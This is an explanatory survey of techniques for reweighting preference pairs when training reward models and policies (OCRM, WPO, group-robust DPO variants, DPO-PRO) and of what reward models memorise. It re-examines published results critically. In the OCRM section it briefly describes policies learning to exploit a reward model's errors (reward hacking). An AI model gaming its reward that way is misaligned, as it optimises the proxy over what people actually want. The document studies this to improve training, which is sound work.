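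The gold model's scores may also differ from people's preferences. One test post is about a dog that has eaten a chocolate bar. The human summary mentions the owner's fear that the dog will die, and the gold model scored it −12.7. A trained policy's summary left out that fear but mentioned the wrecked room, and it scored higher, at −7.1. A higher win rate therefore shows closer agreement with the gold model, but people might not agree that the summaries are better.

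### From policy probabilities to a weight

A pair's importance weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. For a pair to arise, a prompt has to come up, the policy has to write responses A and B, and the judge has to choose between them. The prompts and the judge are the same for both policies, so their probabilities cancel. With π₁ for the starting policy and πᵢ for the current one, this leaves

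weight = [πᵢ(A) / π₁(A)] · [πᵢ(B) / π₁(B)]

If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair gets weight 6. If it is three times as likely to write A but only a third as likely to write B, the weight is 1. The weight doesn't depend on which response the judge preferred, so it doesn't distort the preference probabilities that the model learns.

Developers can calculate this weight only if they know the starting policy's probability for every response. Those probabilities are easy to get when one known model generated all the responses, but often impossible to get when the responses came from several outside models. Language models give every response some positive probability, so the ratio always exists, but responses with tiny probabilities will be missing from any real dataset.

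The larger problem is that the weights can be enormous. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences multiply. If both responses have 50 tokens and the current policy is 20% more likely to write each token, the weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that shows what large weights cost. It concerns the weighted reward model's expected loss on pairs from the current policy, and how far this exceeds the lowest loss that any reward model of the same kind could reach. With probability at least 1 − δ,

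excess loss ≤ 4W · R + W · C · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / n)

Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair and n is the number of pairs. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of this kind can fit random labels on n pairs. R shrinks as n grows if the parameters are bounded.

Both terms grow in proportion to W. If the largest weight increases tenfold, keeping the second term the same size takes 100 times as many pairs. With 278,496 pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.005 · W · C. When W exceeds about 194, this term alone is larger than C, so the bound guarantees nothing.

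### Retraining in rounds

Ideally, developers would retrain the reward model after every policy update, but this would take far too much computation. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) retrains it once per round, for m rounds:

1. The reward model trains on all the pairs, with weights based on the current policy. In the first round, every weight is 1.
2. The policy trains against this reward model on 100,000 samples, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The KL penalty applies to its divergence from the policy at the start of the round.
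3. The researchers reset the optimiser and the value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards.

A run with m = 2 therefore uses one reweighted reward model, and a run with m = 3 uses two. Ordinary PPO penalises divergence from the original policy throughout, but Ackermann and colleagues move the reference point because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy.

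The first test of the method was a toy problem in which the policy chooses points in a square and the reward model has only four hidden units. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with the full importance weights made the reward model accurate again near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds. The starting policy had spread its choices over most of the square, so the old preference pairs covered the areas that the policy later moved into. Language models have far more possible responses, and a dataset can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

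### Results with language models

The table gives win rates for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests from AlpacaFarm. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | DPO | PPO | OCRM, m = 2 | OCRM, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
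| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, each with its own starting policy and preference pairs. The standard deviations are 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for m = 2 and 1.7 for m = 3, so the full method clearly beats PPO in that setting. The other rows come from single runs. For the 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the researchers used GRPO instead of PPO, both with and without OCRM.

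On summaries, PPO ran for 300,000 samples, as many as OCRM with m = 3, so longer policy training does not explain OCRM's gains. Retraining the reward models lengthened a three-round run from about 9 hours to 11 on eight GPUs. In a single longer run with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose to 74.4% with four rounds and 74.9% with five. OCRM also beat PPO on smaller sets of preference pairs, although DPO beat both when data were scarce.

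Ackermann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the summary experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, using it both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the policies. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while OCRM won 62.9% with two rounds and 70.4% with three. The gains therefore don't depend on one particular gold model, but this judge is also a model whose preferences may differ from people's.

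### How much of the gain comes from the weights

OCRM changes several things at once. To separate them, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with some of the changes left out, using a single seed:

| Method | Win rate | Gain over PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | |
| PPO with value network and optimiser resets | 60.0% | 0.4 points |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% | 7.9 points |
| OCRM, m = 2 | 68.6% | 9.0 points |
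| OCRM, m = 3 | 71.7% | 12.1 points |

Moving the KL reference, with the original reward model and no weights, achieved 88% of the gain at m = 2 and 65% at m = 3. That leaves at most 1.1 points at m = 2 and 4.2 points at m = 3 for everything else, including the resets, retraining the reward model, its weights and chance. The standard deviations in the three-seed experiment were 2 to 3 points, so a difference of 1.1 points between single runs means little. Those deviations may overstate the noise here, since each seed in that experiment had different data.

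The weights are an unlikely source of the remaining points because they were almost equal. To keep the variance down, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in two ways. With r for the original weight, the weight they used was

[r / (α + (1 − α) · r)]^η, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.001

The part in brackets can't exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10. Raising it to the power 0.001 then shrinks nearly all the differences.

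A pair whose log ratio, log r, is 100 has an original weight of e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number. Raising this weight to the power of 0.001 gives e^0.1, or 1.105. If the weight is first capped at 10, the result is 10^0.001, or 1.002. A pair with a log ratio of −100 gets a weight of 0.905, so its influence differs from that of the capped pair by only about 11%. If half the pairs had each of these two weights, the effective sample size would be 99.7% of the full dataset.

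An exponent of 0.001 flattens the weights far more than variance control alone seems to require. If the log ratios follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−100 · η²) of the full dataset, where η is the exponent. An exponent of 0.083 would keep half of it, and 0.001 keeps 99.99%. Ackermann and colleagues describe their choice as roughly a geometric mean of the token ratios in a chatbot response of 106 tokens, but that would give an exponent of 1/106, or 0.0094, which is about nine times as large.

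They also tried larger exponents with m = 2. The factors below are calculated from their settings.

| Settings | Weight at log ratio −100 | Weight at log ratio +100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.001, α = 0.9 | 0.905 | 1.002 | 74.4% |
| η = 0.001, no cap | 0.905 | 1.105 | 74.3% |
| η = 0.003, no cap | 0.74 | 1.35 | 70.0% |
| η = 0.01, no cap | 0.37 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| η = 0.03, no cap | 0.05 | 20 | 72.2% |
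| PPO | | | 64.4% |

The results show no trend as the weights become much more unequal, although there should be one if the weights produced the gain. The nearly equal weights in the first row do as well as any. Setting every weight to 1 would probably give much the same result, but Ackermann and colleagues don't report retraining the reward model without weights, which would take about 11 hours on the same eight GPUs.

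Retraining the reward model could help even with equal weights, because a policy learns to exploit the errors of the particular reward model it trains against. A second reward model trained on the same pairs may make slightly different errors, so some of those exploits would stop working. The ablation doesn't test this explanation. On the evidence so far, most of the gain comes from moving the KL reference, some may come from replacing the reward model, and little or none can be credited to weighting.

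### Moving the KL reference without weights

The closest later test, by the same lead author, is *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). It studied the moving KL reference on its own, with one unweighted reward model throughout. It used the same summary task and gold model, but replaced PPO with GRPO and tuned the strength of the KL penalty.

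| Policy | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Pythia 1B reached 78.1% without weights, compared with 73.6% for OCRM in the earlier study. The different algorithm and tuning may explain the gap, but the result shows that a large gain is possible without reweighting. The Pythia 2.8B result also suggests that PPO's 47.3% in the earlier study was an unusually weak baseline, which would have inflated OCRM's 28-point gain.

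Moving the reference repeatedly lets the policy drift further from where it started. In theory, the best policy after k rounds is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty k times weaker, but weakening the penalty, either from the start or in stages, did not work as well. Ackermann and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the path training takes. In each round, the policy settles into a region where small changes to its parameters make little difference to its reward. The reward model's loss on the policy's own responses also fell during this phase, although the reward model did not change. Showing that the reward model is more accurate on new responses is therefore not enough to show that reweighting worked.

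The best evidence that OCRM does more than move the reference comes from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Moving the reference did not help this model in the 2026 study, but OCRM had raised its win rate from 80.5% to 89.6%. The two studies used different algorithms, so their results are only loosely comparable. Even if the extra gain is real, the reward models behind it were trained with the same nearly equal weights, so the retraining is a more likely cause than the weighting.

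Neither change improved chatbots much. In the 2026 study, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, a moving reference changed the win rates of three Qwen models by +0.5, −0.5 and −3.6 points compared with a fixed one. OCRM improved on PPO by only about 3 to 4 points on its chatbot task.

### Weighted Preference Optimization

DPO faces a similar shift, because the policy changes during training while the pairs stay the same. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, addressed it a year earlier with a simpler weight. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the current policy's probability of writing both responses:

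weight = πᵢ(A) · πᵢ(B)

The weighting comes from a thought experiment in which the current policy repeatedly writes pairs of responses and the developer keeps only the pairs already labelled in the dataset. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to the probability that the policy writes both responses, so weighting the existing pairs by that probability has the same effect.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that WPO's weight is not a true importance weight, because it doesn't divide by the probability under the policy that wrote the responses. Suppose that policy wrote one kind of response 80% of the time and another 20%, giving 80 and 20 responses in a dataset of 100, while the current policy writes each kind half the time. Importance weights of 0.625 and 2.5 bring the totals to 50 each. WPO gives both kinds a weight of 0.5, so the 80:20 mix remains. Its correction is exact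 only if the original policy was equally likely to write every response. WPO may still be a reasonable choice when the original probabilities are unknown, as with UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models.

WPO also flattens its weights. Zhou and colleagues replace the probability of each response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long responses don't get vanishingly small weights. They also divide each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. If the policy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected probability is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, and the three tokens get factors of 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. Without this step, a pair could get a low weight merely because its prompt has many good answers.

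In tests on AlpacaEval 2, WPO beat DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates averaged over five seeds. In the mixed setting, the policy generated some of the responses.

| Policy and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, outside responses | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, outside responses | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral-7B, mixed responses | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixed responses | 44.2% | 45.8% |

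If WPO works by correcting a shift, it should help less when some of the responses come from the policy. It helped less for Llama but not for Mistral. Over five passes on UltraFeedback, DPO's performance fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's stayed steady. However, when Llama was trained on mixed responses, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 66.7% after WPO, compared with 75.1% after DPO.

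Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Using the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, while using the preferred response did worse than DPO in most settings. They concluded that rejected responses should resemble what the policy would write. But the gains may have a different explanation. A weight based on the rejected response falls as training makes that response less likely, which reduces the pair's influence on further training.

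This brake matters most when β, which converts log probabilities into reward gaps, is small. Suppose the average token probability of a 100-token rejected response falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the preferred response stays the same. The rejected response's log probability falls by 161. With β = 0.1, the reward gap grows by 16 and the ordinary gradient factor drops almost to zero, so further down-weighting has almost no effect. With β = 0.01, which Zhou and colleagues used, the gap grows by only 1.6 and the factor falls from 0.50 to 0.17. WPO's weight, before its adjustment for predictability, also falls to a fifth of its earlier value, which reduces the combined factor to about 0.03.

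Later tests partly fit this explanation. Ackermann and colleagues ran WPO in their own experiments with β = 0.1, on pairs that the starting policy had written:

| Task and policy | DPO | WPO | OCRM, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
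| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 69.5% |

WPO scored lower than DPO in three of the six settings, including both chatbot tests, although they describe its improvement over DPO as consistent. WPO also got worse with longer training, as DPO did, which conflicts with its steady results on UltraFeedback. OCRM's lead over WPO is weak evidence of which weights are better, because OCRM also has a separate reward model and a policy that learns from its own new responses.

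Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, tested WPO in October 2026 with β = 0.1 and β = 0.01. They trained CosyVoice, a text-to-speech model, to prefer recordings of real people to its own output. The preferred responses came from outside the policy, so there should have been a large shift for WPO to correct. With β = 0.1, the word error rate, which measures how intelligible the speech is, was 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. Both were worse than the model's 3.87% before this training. With β = 0.01, the rates were 29.8% for DPO and 25.6% for WPO, so WPO limited the damage slightly at the setting where the restraint from its weights should matter most. Two other losses, which treat the preferred and rejected responses separately and don't use these weights, kept the rate between 3.67% and 3.77% at both settings.

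## Experiments that weight groups to protect the worst-served

Weights can also apply to whole groups of pairs, such as all the pairs from one country, team of judges or topic. An ordinary reward model is trained to minimise average loss over all judges, so it can fit the majority well and still predict a smaller group's choices badly. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a paper on medical data, warns that a low average loss doesn't guarantee good performance on every group, particularly those with few examples.

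Suppose 90% of judges belong to group A and choose the shorter of two answers 80% of the time. The other 10% belong to group B and choose it 20% of the time. Across both groups, the shorter answer gets 74% of the votes, and a model that learns this share has a log loss of 0.51 on group A's votes and 1.14 on group B's. The average loss of 0.57 is better than a coin flip's 0.69, but group B's loss is far worse.

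### Too few examples or real disagreement

A model may serve a group badly because it was trained on too few of that group's examples. If doctors and other users agree about what makes an answer good, but only 1% of the pairs concern medicine, a single scoring rule could serve everyone. Giving the medical pairs extra weight then helps the model learn that rule sooner, though the effect can disappear if training continues until the model fits every pair.

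Groups A and B have a different problem, because they want opposite things. Weights can only move a single scoring rule from one group's taste towards the other's. If each group gets half of the total weight, the model learns a 50% chance and has a loss of 0.69 on both. Group B is better off than before, but the model's scores no longer depend on length, and the average loss has risen from 0.57 to 0.69. A model that is given each judge's group can learn 80% for A and 20% for B, with a loss of 0.50 on each.

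In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type gets a benefit of 1 from its favourite response and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats all users alike achieves an average benefit of 1/2, while a policy that uses each user's type can achieve 1. They also ran an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the benefit from the best single policy for that group by the benefit from the learned policy. In the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 for a method that treated everyone alike and 1.08 for their method, which uses group membership.

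Majority preferences across groups can also form a cycle, even when each group's own ranking is consistent. If three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can capture such a cycle. Weighting the groups breaks this cycle only if one group gets more than half of the total weight, and the result is then that group's own ranking.

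Developers can avoid the compromise by training a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven countries, starting from a general reward model. It also gave less weight to pairs on which a country's users strongly contradicted the general model. The table shows accuracy on each country's held-out users, averaged over the countries.

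| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% |
| Trained on the country's pairs, equal weights | 62.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% |
| Filter only | 46.9% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% |

The filter keeps only pairs on which the general model disagrees with the country's users, which probably explains why the filter alone pushed accuracy below chance. Adding the weights raised accuracy again, but the combination ended only 0.6 points above ordinary training on the country's data, so most of the improvement over the general model came from the data itself.

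### The worst-group objective and its update

Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently does worst. With L_g for the average loss on group g, the aim is to

minimise the largest L_g over all groups

In practice, the developer keeps a weight α_g for each group, with all the weights summing to 1. After each measurement of the losses, the weights change by

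new α_g = α_g · e^(η · L_g) / Σ α_h · e^(η · L_h)

where η is the step size and the sum runs over all groups h. Take two groups with equal weights, losses of 0.4 and 0.8, and a step size of 1. The two products are 0.5 · e^0.4, or 0.75, and 0.5 · e^0.8, or 1.11. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.40 and 0.60. The model then takes a training step on the loss with these weights.

If the losses didn't change, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.69 after a second update and 0.02 and 0.98 after ten. Normally, the extra weight lowers the worse group's loss, so the weights shift more slowly as the groups' losses get closer.

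### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this update to DPO and to IPO, a variant that penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target. The method adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn different preferences for different groups. It is abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same abbreviation.

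They first tested it on artificial data with two groups and 300 comparisons, using fixed weights inversely proportional to group size as a baseline. When the groups differed only in size, split 20% to 80%, the worst-group update did about as well as the fixed weights or slightly better. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the fixed weights had no effect, while the update lowered the worst group's loss. The update also did clearly better when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. Developers whose groups differ only in size therefore gain little from the more complicated method.

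In one variant, the two groups valued the same features differently, and the model could not tell which group a pair came from. The robust version of IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than plain IPO, but its top-ranked actions were further from the best ones, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The top-ranked actions from the robust version of DPO were the closest to the best ones.

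Their test with a language model used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They took 309 to 712 examples from each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. In each preference pair, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer and the rejected one was another answer picked at random. The pairs therefore represent only the most common view in each country, not the views of people who disagree with it.

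Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, with plain and robust IPO and averaged the results over five seeds. The robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-served country, and its losses varied less between countries. The weights rose for the second and fifth groups, on which the model was already least accurate before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data of the five. The weight update therefore seems to have corrected for a difference in difficulty, which weighting by group size would not have done.

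Testing used only a tenth of the data, which left about 57 questions for Egypt and 31 for China. At 80% accuracy, 57 questions give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The robust run also used twice the learning rate of the plain one and lowered that rate according to the worst group's validation loss instead of the average, so some of the gain may come from these choices. Ramesh and colleagues report no average accuracy over the five countries, so the improvement's effect on average accuracy is unclear.

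### TPO: shifts in groups, prompts and labels

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, argue that group weights leave out two other kinds of shift, since prompts and preferences can also change within a group. Their October 2026 method modifies DPO in three ways:

- **Labels.** The loss assumes that up to a share ρ of the labels may be wrong. For pairs that the model orders as labelled, this is the same as label smoothing with ε = ρ. For the others, it is the ordinary loss.
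- **Prompts.** Before each update, the method slightly changes the numbers that represent the prompt, in the direction that raises the loss most. The model then trains on the altered prompt.
- **Groups.** The weights follow the multiplicative update, but a cap limits how much of the total weight can move away from the training proportions.

For the main test, small language models completed the openings of social-media posts, and a reward model scored the completions for fear and anger. Jian and Yang sorted the pairs into six clusters of similar text, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. For the group shift, they gave the clusters equal shares of the test data. For the prompt shift, they replaced a word with a synonym. For the preference shift, they changed the scoring from mostly fear to mostly anger. A fourth test combined all three shifts.

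The table shows how often each model ordered a pair correctly under the group shift. WDPO is an earlier method that guards against a shift in the data as a whole.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B, average | Qwen 0.5B, worst group | Llama 1B, average | Llama 1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% | 88.2% | 83.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.7% | 77.1% | 84.7% | 79.9% |
| WDPO | 82.7% | 78.9% | 87.2% | 80.9% |
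| Group weights only | 83.0% | 76.8% | 88.6% | 83.4% |
| TPO | 84.6% | 81.7% | 89.1% | 83.5% |

Group weights alone hardly changed the worst group's accuracy, even though they should help most on this test. On Qwen, the gain was 0.6 points, with standard deviations of about 1 point over three seeds. Altering the prompts without group weights raised the worst group's accuracy to 80.4%, so most of TPO's gain on Qwen probably comes from the altered prompts. Across four models, the full method improved worst-group accuracy over DPO by 0.5 to 4.7 points, averaged over the four shifts.

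The test may understate what group weights can do. Matching the even test mix would require moving 32% of the total weight, but Jian and Yang tried caps of at most 20%. They also chose their settings by average accuracy on validation data with the original proportions, which does not favour settings that help a small group. Ramesh and colleagues' method is a special case of the group-weights-only version, so these results are weak evidence against that method when its weights can move freely.

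The preference shift also seems to have been mild. DPO's average accuracy fell by only four points on Qwen and two on Llama, so the fear and anger scores probably agreed on most pairs. Jian and Yang also tested resistance to flipped labels, but they switched off the group and prompt parts, so that test provides no evidence about group weights.

### A public-health application

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applied robust training to a task in which some people could easily lose out. The non-profit ARMMAN runs a phone service for mothers, and its health workers can call only some of them each week. The researchers simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 weekly calls. A language model turned instructions such as "prioritise older mothers" into a formula for allocating the calls.

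DPO-PRO protects against unreliable judgements rather than weighting groups of mothers. It shifts each pair's preference probability q away from the response the model currently favours, by up to √(ρ · q · (1 − q)). With ρ = 0.1, if the model favours response A, a 50% preference for A becomes 34% and a 90% preference becomes 81%. The shift is largest when the judge is undecided, which makes the model less likely to become confident about close calls.

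GPT-4o mini judged the training pairs. The table gives the average reward under human-designed formulas, and how often GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting allocation to a reference allocation.

| Method | Reward, original labels | Reward, 30% flipped | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
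| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

Every version of DPO-PRO earned more reward than DPO, by up to 6%, but the win rates were mixed. Flipping 30% of the labels raised DPO's reward by 4%, so gains of this size are hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues suggest that the flips may have reduced overfitting to labels that were already noisy. They don't report how the worst-served mothers fared, so the study supports the claim that DPO-PRO is robust to uncertain labels but doesn't show whether it protects disadvantaged groups.

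### Costs and the researchers' replies

Worst-group training needs to know which group each pair came from. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone can't reveal hidden types of judge, although rankings of three or more responses can. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that developers can't learn which response has the higher average reward without information about the judges. Suppose 60% of people rate A 2 points above B, and 40% rate B 4 points above A. B has the higher average reward, by 0.4 points, but under the Bradley–Terry model A wins 54% of the votes. Clustering like Jian and Yang's doesn't require group labels, but it groups similar texts, so it may not separate people with different tastes.

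Noisy groups are a more serious problem because they gain weight without any benefit. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges can reflect ambiguity or different values as well as mistakes, and training a single scoring rule cannot remove it. Suppose 40% of one group's labels are wrong at random, and 10% of another's. The lowest average losses any model can reach on these groups are 0.67 and 0.33. If both groups are at these limits and start with equal weight, ten updates with a step size of 1 raise the noisy group's share to 97%. The cleaner group starts to regain weight only when its loss exceeds 0.67, at which point the model predicts its choices hardly better than a coin flip.

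Weighting groups can also lower average accuracy. In Jian and Yang's experiments, group weights alone lowered Qwen's average accuracy from 86.9% to 84.9% on test data with the original group proportions, and the worst group did no better. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), however, describes the loss of average accuracy in earlier work on worst-group training as small.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too cautious. They propose minimising a mixture of the average loss and the worst group's loss, where a parameter χ sets the share given to the worst group's loss. With five equally important groups and χ = 0.5, every group keeps at least 10% of the weight and none gets more than 60%. They leave the choice of χ to future work. They expect no significant advantage from their method when groups are similar in size and difficulty. Jian and Yang use a cap to limit the weights in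 a similar way, and note that its best value may vary between tasks.

Brodkey and colleagues instead change the goal, with a guarantee that compares the policy's result for each group with that of the best single policy for that group. The policy therefore has a lower standard to meet for a group whose members disagree, and that group does not set the standard for everyone else. The method needs each user's group memberships both during training and when the policy answers.

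### Groups absent from training

Worst-group training offers some protection to new groups that resemble a mixture of the known ones. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that minimising the worst group's loss is equivalent to minimising the highest loss over all possible mixtures of the training groups. For example, if a new country's preference pairs looked like a mixture of Egypt's and Japan's, the loss on them would not exceed the higher of those two countries' losses. The guarantee would not apply if people in the new country had tastes found in neither.

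None of these experiments tests on a group that was absent from the training data. Ramesh and colleagues used the same five countries for training and testing, and Jian and Yang changed the proportions of the same six clusters. Oh and colleagues tested on new users, but from countries already in the training data. Leaving one country out of training at a time, as Ouyang and colleagues did with groups of labellers for InstructGPT, would show whether the gains extend to new countries.

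## Shortcuts: what reward models memorise and whether weights remove it

A reward model can also fail on new data because it has learned a shortcut, a feature such as length that correlates with preference in the training data but doesn't cause it. Reweighting the training pairs could break that correlation. Whether it does depends partly on how much the model has learned general rules rather than memorised individual pairs.

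### Counterfactual memorisation

Verhoeven and colleagues separated the two by comparing reward models that had trained on a pair with reward models that had not. Counterfactual memorisation is the chance that a model orders the pair correctly in the first case minus the chance in the second. Three invented pairs show how it works:

| Pair | Chance when in training | Chance when held out | Memorisation |
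|---|---|---|---|
| A thorough answer beats a careless one | 97% | 94% | 0.03 |
| A one-word answer beats a long one | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| Two similar answers on a disputed topic | 55% | 52% | 0.03 |

The first and third pairs get the same score, but the model has a rule that covers the first and has learned almost nothing about the third. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed the two chances separately as well as the difference between them.

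They trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 25 subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was missing from five of the 25 subsets. They held out all of a user's pairs together, so a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from their other conversations. The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, who rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The second, the English part of Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, who each time chose the best of four responses from a single model.

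The researchers trained for three passes, although validation results were best after one, because they wanted the memorisation to be visible. The two extra passes lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment, so heavy memorisation did only modest harm on new pairs from the same source.

### What the reward models memorised

To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues recorded how the two responses in each pair differed in length, tone, politeness and dozens of other features. They also included the datasets' information about the users and about the models that wrote the responses. They then used a small neural network to predict each pair's chance of being memorised from these features. Its predictions accounted for between a third and nearly two thirds of the variation. The table shows the average size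 of the effect that each group of features had on the predictions.

| Features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community, in training | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference strength | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Model that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| User | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The more strongly a user preferred one response, the better the models did on that pair after training on it, but on held-out PRISM pairs preference strength made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. In their view, a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise the subtle ones. They suggest that the models lowered their training loss by widening the score gap on pairs they already ordered correctly. This explanation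 is incomplete, since the gradient factor shrinks on such pairs. Strongly preferred responses may also differ more from the rejected ones, so that each training step moves the two scores further apart.

The loss for PRISM also included a margin based on users' ratings, which may have made the models fit strong preferences more closely. The same pattern appeared with Community Alignment, whose loss had no such margin, although the researchers had to estimate preference strength there from prompts that several users had answered.

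The reward models also memorised incidental features of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did. This is partly legitimate, because some language models write better answers. But when a usually popular language model lost, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. A preference for one language model's style does little to help judge responses from a model released later.

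In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that their English and topics were no different from other users'. They conclude that the models memorised the recruitment round. But because education and recruitment round nearly coincide, a real difference in taste would produce the same result.

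Length showed the reverse pattern, with a larger effect on held-out pairs. The models had learned that longer and more complex responses win, applied this rule to new pairs and memorised the exceptions in the training data. Similarly, they predicted that compliant answers would beat refusals and memorised the cases in which a user preferred a refusal. A second analysis used a neural network to find features instead of relying on a prepared list. It linked high memorisation in PRISM to very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word, but found little that distinguished the memorised pairs in Community Alignment.

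These findings are all associations, so they don't prove that a feature caused the memorisation. Each held-out chance is estimated from only five training runs, so the estimates are noisy. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model on PRISM gave strongly correlated results, with slightly more memorisation. Many current reward models are larger, though. The researchers trained low-rank corrections, which tend to memorise less than full training, but they made three passes over the data, which leads to more memorisation than the usual one or two.

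### Implications for weighting

Verhoeven and colleagues did not test any weights, so what follows is inference from their findings.

Filters that favour strong preferences may increase memorisation, because they concentrate training on the pairs that these models memorised most. Policies trained on the filtered data still improved, so the harm may be small when training is short.

Giving more weight to pairs that break a shortcut, such as those in which a short answer wins, may weaken the shortcut while a model is still learning general rules. But the models memorised such pairs one by one, so in a long training run the extra weight might only make models memorise them sooner.

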